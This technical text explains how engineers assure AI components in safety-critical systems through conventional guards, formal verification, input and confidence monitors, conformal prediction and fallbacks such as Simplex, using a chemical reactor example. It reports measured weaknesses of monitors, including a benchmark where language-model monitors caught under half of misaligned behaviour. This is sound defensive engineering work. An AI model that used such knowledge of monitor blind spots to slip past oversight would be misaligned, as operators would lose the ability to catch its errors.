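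The oracle also has to take the guard into account. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose main system correctly calculates that a manoeuvre is safe but would probably trigger the emergency system, so the car has to choose a less efficient manoeuvre to avoid unnecessary braking. They conclude that engineers should design the layers of protection together, while keeping the differences that make the layers useful.

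### Guards that have to perceive the world

The reactor guard works because a few conventional sensors provide most of the information it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this with two kinds of model. A *local model* describes the current surroundings, such as the vessel's temperature or the positions of nearby cars. A *domain model* describes how those things behave, such as how a reaction releases heat or how long a car takes to stop. Engineers can often write the domain model, but may need AI to build the local model.

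Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if conventional guards, which use no AI for perception or action, can check and enforce its critical safety properties. It is *unassuredly guarded* if the guards depend on AI. The definition includes perception because even a perfectly programmed safety check is useless if it relies on wrong information about its surroundings.

One example of an assuredly guarded system is an unmanned aircraft that AI controls and that is safe as long as it stays within a particular block of airspace, called a *geofence*. A conventional navigation system determines the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the AI if the aircraft is about to leave the geofence. The guard needs no cameras and no information about the AI's intended actions. This works only because staying inside the geofence is enough for safety. If other aircraft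 could enter the same airspace, the guard would also have to detect them.

A self-driving car faces this problem constantly. Engineers can write conventional rules for braking distances and safe gaps, but if the guard applies them to the AI perception system's model of the car's surroundings, and that system misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits the pedestrian.

One compromise is a simple emergency brake that uses radar and conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this is enough, because cars face many hazards besides hitting something in front. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. They also cite dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis obstructed emergency services, often with no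 collision for a brake to prevent.

They also give the opposing argument that, although accidents may have many causes, a car can do little in the last second except brake or swerve, so a small set of emergency functions might handle most accidents. This makes the choice of response easier, but the guard still has to detect the danger in time and avoid false alarms, because braking hard for every harmless object can itself cause accidents.

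Bloomfield and Rushby discuss three ways to reduce the problem. The first is diversity, which means using several perception systems with different designs or training data. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 100 million. But some situations are difficult for every system. In San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, and Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included such an event. Engineers may be able to justify modest confidence in independence, but not enough to simply multiply the two failure rates.

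Rare situations also limit how much developers can learn from experience. In one example, a system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million demands, and another has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, developers will have seen essentially all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second.

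Diverse AI guards are still useful as an intermediate layer. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system designed to keep the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system for final protection. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, even if the safety argument relies mainly on the shutdown system. In a car, the main system might classify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A conventional emergency guard would detect only an obstacle and brake hard when the car got close. A separate AI safety system could treat the object as an obstacle earlier and change lanes, so the emergency guard would not have to brake.

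The second approach is to give the guard a simpler perception task. The main system needs to recognise a pedestrian or a cyclist to predict where they will go. The guard could detect objects without classifying them and surround each one with a generous safety zone. This might have helped at Tempe, where Uber's system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. A guard that tracked her only as an object would not have discarded them for that reason. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that simpler perception is more trustworthy, but add that credible evidence for this is hard to provide.

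Another proposal is to divide driving into narrow sets of conditions, each with its own conventional guard. Radar and emergency braking might be enough in traffic. On a fast road, the guard could look further ahead with cameras and reduce the car's speed. The car would need another assured component to recognise which conditions apply, since choosing the wrong guard could remove the protection.

The third approach is to change how people use the system. An autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares a road with cars and pedestrians, but not if it has its own isolated track. This removes the cause of the difficulty, and is the most convincing of the three approaches if the track keeps people out, but it gives up some of the flexibility that made autonomous driving attractive. Similarly, if the reactor's engineers diluted the liquids until the adiabatic rise was less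 than 60 K, even a whole unreacted charge could not take the vessel from 80 °C to 140 °C, but each batch would yield less product.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements. In the table, a backup guard uses no AI, while an action guard applies conventional rules to a local model that AI has built.

| Arrangement | Assurance for the whole system |
|---|---|
| AI perception and actions without a guard | None |
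| The same with a backup guard | Strong, where the backup covers the hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
| An action guard that shares the main system's local model | None, because a perception error affects both |
| A shared-model action guard and a backup guard | Strong because of the backup, which has to act less often |
| An action guard with its own AI perception | None without a comparison of the two local models |
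| Several AI perception systems that build one local model, with an action guard | Weak |
| The same with a backup guard | Strong, with better grounds for expecting few demands on the backup |
| The same with several backup guards for different conditions | Strong, with more suitable interventions |

A second AI perception system could detect a pedestrian that the first one missed, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree that separate models should improve safety. Their low rating for this arrangement reflects what engineers can justify, which may be less than what the system achieves. All the arrangements with strong assurance have a conventional backup, so a self-driving car on open roads can get that rating only if its engineers solve the problem of crude or incomplete interventions.

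### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. If an oracle can choose among five feed rates in each minute of a 50-minute batch, there are about 9 × 10³⁴ possible schedules. Finding a fast and safe one may be very difficult, but checking one schedule for cooling failures takes only 50 simulator runs.

Mathematical proofs are an even clearer case. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because a proof checker rejects any invalid attempt. The checker is a small program that engineers can verify separately. A model can therefore produce many invalid proofs without causing harm, provided it eventually finds a valid one.

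Adelard makes a similar point about design work. An AI system that proposes many bad designs can still be useful if conventional tools reliably identify a good one. The oracle's failure rate then mainly affects how long the search takes. This approach suits work done in advance better than decisions during an emergency, when the system may run out of time before it finds an acceptable answer.

The reactor's temperature forecasts are harder to check than its feed schedules. A conventional program can reject a forecast that contradicts basic physics, but it would need a good model of the reaction to determine whether 95 °C or 110 °C is right. Engineers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by asking the AI for a plan instead of a forecast, then checking that the plan keeps the reactor safe.

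Bloomfield and Rushby note that a checking tool may be unable to analyse an unusual design, such as an asymmetric aircraft that an aerodynamic simulator cannot handle. They also discuss AI systems that justify an answer with a formal argument. A program can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but it must also establish that the premises are true. For a claim about the real world, this may be as hard as checking the original answer.

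Repeated attempts also increase the chance that the checker accepts a bad answer. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000 and each attempt is independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 bad answers is about 1%. The chance can be higher if the oracle searches for the fastest schedule, because this search, like the one for the highest feed rate, favours cases where the predicted temperature is too low. Engineers should therefore test the guard on answers from the oracle's search as well as on ordinary operating data.

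### Proving that the guard's software is correct

Testing can show that a guard works in many cases. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification in every case the proof covers. It is attractive for guards because they are often small and have precise requirements, but it has usually been too expensive.

AI is reducing the work that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs previously took experts years, which made them impractical for most software. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), Claude's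 proofs run to 180 million lines.

The proofs cover 239 starting points that testers use to feed inputs to the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that, for inputs smaller than 64 MB in a modelled computing environment, the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They do not show that the libraries always calculate the right result.

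A guard needs both kinds of proof. The reactor guard must not crash, and it must refuse every feed rate that would take the calculated temperature above 140 °C. The second requirement is short enough to write down precisely, and the guard is far smaller than most of the software in Anthropic's project. The project did not include safety guards, so it provides no direct figure for what such a proof would cost. But it makes formal verification realistic for many more guards, including more elaborate ones that depend on the state of the plant. The AI would help write the proof but play no part in the guard's operation.

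Making proofs easier to produce does not make it easier to choose the right requirement. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification, and that writing these has become the bottleneck. For the reactor, a proof could show that the guard correctly applies an adiabatic temperature rise of 150 K. If a change of supplier raised the true figure to 180 K, the guard would still allow a fraction of 0.4 at 80 °C, and a cooling failure could take the vessel to 152 °C. The proof would still be valid, so the engineers would have to measure the reaction itself to find the error.

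## Detecting answers that should not be trusted

The reactor's output guard can block a dangerous feed rate, but it can't detect that a forecast of 95 °C should have been 150 °C. Engineers therefore look for indirect signs that a forecast is unreliable. An *input monitor* checks whether the current inputs lie within the operating domain and resemble the training data. A *confidence monitor* uses the network's internal state or the uncertainty it outputs to estimate whether the forecast is reliable. If either monitor raises an alarm, the system discards the forecast and a fallback takes over.

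### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A network can answer correctly on an unusual input and wrongly on a familiar one, as these cases from the reactor show.

| | Right forecast | Wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Normal production | A pump failure like those in the training data, with a forecast far too low |
| Unusual input | Cooling water at 27 °C, just outside the operating domain, with an accurate forecast | A kind of blockage missing from the training data, with a forecast far too low |

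The engineers want to find wrong forecasts, but an input monitor checks only for unusual inputs. It would reject the accurate forecast at 27 °C and accept the wrong one for the pump failure.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) recommends that input monitors ignore the network's internal values, because an alarm based on those values would not show whether the input was unusual or the network had misread it. The paper first applies rules about the operating domain, then compares the input with the training data, and examines the network's internal values only after the network has run.

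### An input monitor step by step

Dario and colleagues built an input monitor for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

1. They measured four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges.
2. They fitted a statistical distribution to each property.
3. They set a range for each property that excludes extreme values, such as the outermost 1%.
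4. For each new image, the monitor measures the same properties and rejects the image if any of them is out of range.

If each range excluded 1% of familiar images and the properties were independent, the monitor would reject about 4% of familiar images.

Checking each input against its own range can miss unusual combinations of inputs. Suppose the reactor's feed rate and cooling flow usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. A high feed rate with a low cooling flow, each two standard deviations from its average, could pass both range checks. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average while allowing for correlation, is about 9 for this combination but only about 2 when both values are high.

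Another approach uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the inputs into a few numbers and then rebuilds them. It tends to rebuild inputs badly if they are unlike its training data, so a large *reconstruction error* is a warning that the answer may not be trustworthy.

Like the operating domain, the data that define what counts as familiar have to include cooling failures, mostly simulated ones. Otherwise the monitor would reject the forecasts during a cooling failure, when they matter most.

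Some limits of an operating domain, such as suitable lighting in an image, are hard to check automatically. Adelard suggests choosing a narrower domain that engineers can monitor, or changing the surroundings, for example by installing lamps and measuring the light level.

### A confidence monitor step by step

Many networks return each answer with a score that looks like a probability. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) explains that these scores are mostly not real probabilities and tend to be overconfident because they come from the training data. Engineers can *calibrate* them on separate data, so that about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are right.

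An ensemble provides a different signal, the disagreement between its forecasts. The engineers train five copies of the forecaster with different random seeds and send each copy the same query. In normal production the copies might forecast 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.6 °C. After a blockage they might forecast 96, 97, 99, 101 and 132 °C, with a standard deviation of 15 °C. If the limit on the standard deviation is 5 °C, the monitor rejects the second set.

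Once the cooling stops, this check could expose the difference between the networks that assumed 60 and 180 kilowatts of heat, but it could not expose an error that every copy shares.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, developed the *uncertainty wrapper* to estimate a network's uncertainty from outside. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, describe how it works for a network that recognises German traffic signs:

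1. A *scope model* checks whether the network is in use where its developers intended, for instance by checking that the car is in Germany.
2. A *quality model* measures conditions that make the task harder, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens.
3. A decision tree divides these conditions into groups with similar error rates. Experts can read the tree and check whether it makes sense.
4. Engineers count the network's errors in each group on separate calibration data. From the counts they calculate an upper limit on the group's true error rate, at a chosen level of confidence.

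In operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and returns that group's limit as the uncertainty. Limits for small groups are conservative, so even with no errors in 200 independent samples, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 3.4%.

For 65.9% of their test cases, Groß and colleagues obtained an uncertainty of 0.72% at this level of confidence. Establishing a limit that low requires at least 956 independent samples without an error. Their calibration images came from 392 recorded approaches to signs, each repeated with different simulated conditions, so the samples were less independent than the calculation requires.

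The wrapper in this test also used earlier images of the same sign. A majority vote over successive images reduced the average error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%. Multiplying the uncertainties of successive images made the combined uncertainty far too low, because dirt or fog affects one image after another. Groß and colleagues instead gave the decision tree information about the sequence, such as how many earlier answers agreed with the current one.

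Jöckel and colleagues applied wrappers to networks that classify blood cells from 100 donors. For one cell type, adding information about how densely the measurements cluster reduced the estimates' mean squared error only slightly, from 0.00286 to 0.00279. Both studies used only data from within the intended scope and left out the scope model. They therefore tested whether wrappers can rank familiar cases by difficulty, but not whether they can detect unfamiliar ones.

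*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a related method that keeps updating a separate record for each situation. After n successes or failures, the share of belief that the evidence has not settled is 2 / (n + 2). If the reactor's forecaster has 998 results from normal production and 2 from blocked pipes, this share is 0.2% for normal production but 50% for blockages. A single record for all 1,000 results would hide the difference. The method assumes that the failure rate stays roughly constant within each situation.

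### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* adds a margin to an answer so that the range contains the true value with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a four-step procedure. For example, the reactor's engineers might want an upper bound on the peak temperature that holds in 90% of cooling failures, and have 99 representative failures that they did not use in training.

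1. They choose a measure of error, here the true peak minus the forecast.
2. They calculate this error for each of the 99 failures.
3. They sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n cases and a permitted miss rate α, they take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose it is 14 °C.
4. They add 14 °C to each new forecast, so that 100 °C becomes "at most 114 °C".

The coverage guarantee is:

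P(true peak ≤ forecast + margin) ≥ 1 − α

It holds because, apart from ties, the new failure's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, and so has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The network doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one will need a large and perhaps useless margin.

This reasoning requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable, but records from a plant whose pipes are gradually clogging are not. Acting on the predictions can also break exchangeability. If operators use the new bounds to run the reactor closer to its limit, later failures will start from different conditions than the calibration cases.

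The 90% is also an average over all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. A method that is always right for the larger group and always wrong for the smaller one still has 90% coverage. At the reactor, the bound could hold for every pump failure but fail for every blockage. The engineers could calibrate the bound separately for each type of failure, but they would then need enough examples of both.

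The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different guarantee for a single calibrated predictor, which is what a plant uses. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the true coverage of one predictor usually lies between about 84% and 95%. Stricter targets need more cases. For a miss rate of 0.5%, which matches the trip's PFD of 0.005, the procedure gives no finite margin with fewer than 199 failures in the calibration set.

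*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods, though the team includes the wrapper's developers. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. Combining the two gave the best sets of possible answers, judged by how well the sets adapted to difficult cases. Ensembles, by contrast, provide no statistical guarantee on their own.

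### When operation differs from the calibration data

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs, and recommends making the AI itself more robust to them. It also warns engineers not to treat a network's confidence value as a probability or base reliability calculations on it. A confidence monitor usually depends on the network it checks, so it has many of the same assurance problems.

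The argument for wrappers and conformal methods is that they calculate a probability from the network's measured errors on separate data instead of using the network's own confidence. This answers Adelard's objection if the calibration data resemble the inputs in operation, and the two positions differ on that assumption. Adelard points out that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs depend on a similar assumption about the training data.

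*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows how badly these methods can fail on patients from outside the hospital that supplied the training data. Five models learned to recognise chronic kidney disease from the records of an Indian hospital. On test patients from the same hospital, conformal prediction with a 90% target covered the right answer in 80–98% of cases. On 97 patients from Boston, coverage fell to 21–25%. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from at most 0.022 to between 0.68 and 0.76.

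The test was deliberately severe. The disease was much rarer in the Boston group, and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data. An input monitor that checked each value's range would have accepted these values because they were chosen to be typical. The reactor's program should therefore report a missing reading as missing instead of substituting an average.

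*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Statistical tests detected a change in the data for all eight tasks but did not predict which would lose the most coverage. Models that relied heavily on one input tended to do worse, though this pattern was much weaker for neural networks.

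In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) reduced the loss of coverage by recalibrating for the new conditions, but this made the sets of possible answers larger. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the margin as prediction errors appear, which lets a system switch to its fallback earlier. Its guarantee limits the share of time steps with excessive errors, but those errors could all occur in one emergency. In the reactor, there would also be little time to adjust the margin, because the true 20-minute peak is known only after 20 minutes, and a complete blockage leaves ten minutes to stop the feed.

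In normal production, the engineers collect about half a million forecasts a year and can keep checking their calibration, so a measured probability of false alarms is reasonable. For missed cooling failures, Adelard's caution is more convincing, because the plant has only about two real failures in ten years, and the calculated probability depends mainly on the simulator.

### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

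Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images by a strict accuracy standard. The table shows the share of wrong answers each monitor caught, the share of right answers it rejected, and the error rate among the answers it accepted, all calculated from their results.

| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Errors among accepted answers |
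|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Rules on the aircraft's position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Input monitor with four image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Confidence monitor on the network's internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The input monitor did barely better than rejecting images at random. The three monitors together caught almost half the errors, but they also rejected so many correct answers that the accepted answers were only slightly more accurate than before. The confidence monitor alone provided most of this improvement with far fewer rejections.

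The input monitor was more useful on deliberately degraded images. With strong random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected every image, including those the network got right. With slight brightening, the monitor rejected 85% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones. With moderate frosted blur, it rejected only 16% of the wrong answers and 22% of the right ones. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors still reject too many right answers for safety-critical use.

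A high detection rate in other tests may be the share of unusual inputs detected rather than the share of wrong answers. *Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a network that inspects welds at Renault. In an independent test on 11,000 images, the monitor detected 90–100% of the images with substantial brightness or blur problems, but raised too many false alarms. The test did not measure how many wrong weld classifications the monitor caught.

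Detection is much harder when false alarms have to be rare. *TERMon* (2026) detected only 13.6% of images from an unfamiliar data set at a false-alarm rate of 1.03%. At those rates, 100 successive unfamiliar images would raise about 14 alarms, compared with about one for 100 familiar images. A lasting change is therefore easier to notice than a single strange input, but 100 forecasts for the reactor take 100 minutes.

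Monitors of language models face the same trade-off. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a model trained to recognise bad outputs caught an average of 38.8% of cases of misaligned behaviour at a 1% false-alarm rate. The average rose to 44.8% when the monitor also used two measures of how unusual the text was.

Many benchmarks instead report the AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains that this is not enough to choose a monitor, because a monitor in operation has a single alarm threshold. The benchmark therefore also reports the false-alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of anomalies. A rate near 95% means the monitor provides almost no information. For one of the nine types of anomaly, the monitor with the best AUROC did not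 have the fewest false alarms.

### How many alarms are real

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if untrustworthy answers are rare. Suppose 1% of the reactor's forecasts are untrustworthy, and a monitor catches 90% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of the good ones. Among 10,000 forecasts, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 untrustworthy ones and raise 495 false alarms on the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be real.

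At one forecast a minute, the monitor raises about 84 alarms a day, of which 13 are real and 71 are false. It also misses one or two untrustworthy forecasts a day. If only 0.1% of forecasts were untrustworthy, 1.8% of the alarms would be real.

These alarms would also leave 5.9% of queries with "no answer", while the forecaster's specification allows at most 0.1%. Eliminating false alarms would not be enough, because the real alarms alone amount to 0.9%. The engineers would have to improve the forecaster or find a way to tolerate more missing answers.

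Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the total to about 20 alarms a day, of which 65% would be real. The engineers could also require several alarms in a row, but this delays the response, and false alarms may come in runs because the plant's readings change slowly.

### Declining to answer

*Abstention* means returning "no answer" when the uncertainty exceeds a limit. A stricter limit usually makes the remaining answers more accurate, but leaves more queries unanswered. Engineers therefore have to report both the error rate among accepted answers and the share of queries answered.

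*SafeGround* (2026) detects untrustworthy answers from AI models that locate items on a computer screen. It measures how much a model's answers vary when the same query is repeated, and accepts only answers whose uncertainty is below a limit. It then uses calibration data to put an upper bound on the error rate of accepted answers. For example, if 5 of 500 accepted calibration answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 1%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 2.1%. The method works less well if a model gives nearly the same answer every time, because the variation then reveals little about uncertainty.

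Language models can also abstain by saying they do not know. One way to measure this is to take the questions a model fails to answer correctly and count how often it guessed instead of abstaining.

This guessing rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it differs from the overall error rate. A model that fails on 20 of 100 questions and guesses on 60% of those gives 12 wrong answers and leaves 8 questions unanswered. A model that fails on 70 and guesses on 10% of those gives 7 wrong answers but leaves 63 questions unanswered. Engineers who want a language model to answer questions about the reactor should measure how many questions it answers wrongly and how many it leaves unanswered. The test questions should be about that plant and include some whose answers are not in the available documents.

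## Falling back to a safe state in time

When a guard or monitor rejects an oracle's answer, the equipment keeps running and still needs a command. A *fallback* is the controller, person or safe state that takes over. It must start early enough to succeed from whatever state the equipment has reached by then.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the *Simplex architecture* for this purpose in 1998. Sha later summarised the idea as using simplicity to control complexity. The architecture has three parts:

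- **Advanced controller.** It performs well, but engineers cannot fully verify it.
- **Simple controller.** It may perform worse, but engineers can verify that it keeps the equipment safe.
- **Decision logic.** It chooses which controller commands the equipment.

At the reactor, the advanced controller would be the network and the program that turns its forecasts into feed rates. The simple controller can recover the equipment only from certain states, so the decision logic has to switch to it before the equipment leaves those states.

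In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested this on a pendulum kept upright by a motor, with a neural network as the advanced controller. They calculated an index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. It is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which they expect the simple controller to recover. Every 2 milliseconds, the decision logic checks the index and whether the network has delivered a new command. In one test, a push sent the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control, and the simple controller brought it back.

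If the logic checks only the present state, one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues note that the logic should predict the next state, but they left this step out because computing time was short, their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, add a buffer zone by switching at a boundary inside the safe region, which leaves time for computing, communication and the actuators' response. They also warn that a simple controller may lose its guarantee if the real equipment behaves differently from the model used to verify the controller.

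### The runtime-assurance standard ASTM F3269

ASTM International published its standard F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers *run-time assurance* as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. A safety monitor checks the system during operation, and when necessary a switch transfers control to a *recovery function*, which may be a person.

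In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the draft second edition of the standard, which they helped to write. Under the draft, the monitor, switch and recovery function need the same assurance level that the complex function's task requires. If stopping the reactor's feed is a SIL 2 function, engineers have to build all three to a comparable level. They would struggle to meet this requirement with a confidence monitor that reads the network's internal values. But F3269 allows the monitor to watch the equipment instead, for example by using conventional instruments to check whether the vessel is approaching a temperature limit.

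Engineers must also check *coverage*, which means that every condition in which the complex function operates has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, they must add it or prohibit operation in that condition. For instance, if the reactor's fallback depends on a tank of cold liquid, the oracle may not control the feed while the tank is empty, however good its forecasts are.

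### Choosing a fallback

The right fallback depends on what the equipment needs in order to stay safe.

| Fallback | Suitable when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Stopping removes the hazard | The equipment needs power or motion to stay safe |
| Hold the last valid command | The gap is short and conditions change slowly | Conditions change while the command stays the same |
| Conventional controller | It can keep the equipment safe with reliable sensors | The equipment is already beyond recovery, or both controllers use the same faulty sensor |
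| Reduced operation | A lower speed or load leaves more time to respond | The hazard keeps growing, or slow operation creates a new one |
| Human takeover | The person has enough time, information and control | The danger develops too fast, or too many requests arrive at once |

Even for a shutdown, the design must specify which equipment stops and which keeps running. Cutting all power to the reactor would stop the stirrer and the cooling pump as well as the feed. Unreacted liquid could then collect in one part of the vessel and react suddenly when mixing resumed. The safer action is to close the feed valve and keep the stirrer and any remaining cooling running.

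Holding the last command is reasonable if one forecast goes missing during normal production. But if the cooling has failed, every further minute of feed makes the reactor more dangerous, so a timer should end the hold after a minute or two. Reducing the feed after a cooling failure would only delay the danger. A conventional controller could feed at a fixed, cautious rate while the cooling works and stop the feed if the cooling fails.

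Nesti and colleagues combined reduced operation with a shutdown in a small rover that drove along corridors. Laser measurements defined three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, one in the middle zone to 1 metre per second, and one in the inner zone stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safety system issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

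### Equipment with no safe stopped state

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre that keeps it flying. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The fallback is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, away from a boundary the aircraft must not cross. The computer repeatedly predicts whether the aircraft would stay within its limits if it began the turn now. As the margin shrinks, the computer gradually blends the pilot's commands with those for the turn, using a method based on control barrier functions, to avoid a sudden change of control.

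In September 2024 the system completed all 14 test points in five flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. Delays in the aircraft's response let the g-force exceed its limit by fractions of a g. A human pilot supplied the commands, so the flights tested the protection more than they tested any AI. The level turn is safe only if the surrounding airspace is clear.

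Some recovery manoeuvres are dangerous in particular situations. When the F-16's automatic ground-collision system predicts a crash, it levels the wings and pulls the aircraft up. Requirements reproduced in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) prohibit this manoeuvre during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly. A fallback therefore has its own operating domain, which may be smaller than the oracle's.

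If no manoeuvre can keep an aircraft safe, engineers may have to accept its loss. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German project for unmanned cargo aircraft that fly over unpopulated land. If an aircraft leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before it can reach a populated area. This protects people on the ground, but would be unacceptable with passengers on board.

Another approach uses learning in the recovery itself. *RAYA* (2026) tested a method for small drones in which a neural network helps estimate whether the drone can still recover. The drones flew in moving air, either with altered aerodynamics or with a loss of motor performance that their controllers had no information about. RAYA completed all five flights in each condition, although one drone touched the floor before recovering. The three comparison controllers completed no flights. Five successes in five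 flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Because the method relies on a learned estimate, it is also not the simple, verified controller that Simplex requires.

### A time budget for the reactor

A fallback is fast enough if all the delays before it takes effect add up to less than the time available:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to act < time to the point of no return

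In the earlier example of a complete blockage, the vessel warms from 80 °C by 3 °C a minute, the liquid already in it adds another 30 °C, and the feed has to stop within 10 minutes. If the engineers add a *quench*, an injection of cold liquid that lowers the final temperature by 6 °C, the point of no return comes 12 minutes after the cooling fails. The vessel is at 116 °C by then, and stopping the feed and quenching would let it reach 116 + 30 − 6 = 140 °C, the reactor's limit.

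A new forecast takes one minute. To avoid reacting to a single false alarm, the monitor waits until the alarm has persisted for three more minutes. An operator then needs ten minutes to understand the problem and act, whereas an automatic feed stop and quench takes 1.5 minutes.

| | Operator | Automatic fallback |
|---|---|---|
| New forecast | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Confirmation by the monitor | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
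| Feed stop and quench | 10 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Total | 14 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Time left before the point of no return | None, 2 minutes too late | 6.5 minutes |
| Vessel temperature when the action takes effect | 122 °C | 96.5 °C |
| Highest temperature afterwards | At least 146 °C, so the reaction runs away | 120.5 °C |

The conventional trip should stop the feed long before the operator does. The operator's response therefore matters only if the trip has failed, and then it comes too late. Even if the monitor took no time to confirm, the operator would have only one minute to spare. The engineers should claim no safety credit for the operator's response.

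The automatic fallback has a comfortable margin here, but the 12 minutes apply only to the example's starting state, in which the unreacted fraction is 0.2. At the same temperature and feed rate, a fraction of 0.3 would leave 7 minutes and a fraction of 0.4 only 2. A fallback that takes 5.5 minutes is therefore fast enough only up to a fraction of about 0.33. The output guard's higher limit of 0.4 still depends on a feed stop triggered directly by the cooling-flow reading, without waiting for the forecast and its confirmation.

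The budget should also use the longest permitted delays. The forecaster's specification allows 75 seconds for a failure to show up in a forecast, which brings the total to 5.75 minutes. The engineers should test the actual valve and quench, since a valve that sticks for two minutes uses more time than the calculation allows for the whole action.

### Whether a conventional backup is possible

Adelard argues that a conventional backup for an AI component is unlikely to be possible, because of what the AI does, so any handover would probably be to a person. However, the Bureau of Indian Standards' text of TR 5469 includes a backup without AI among its recommended architectures. This backup may be "suboptimal", and could be another controller or switching off the power.

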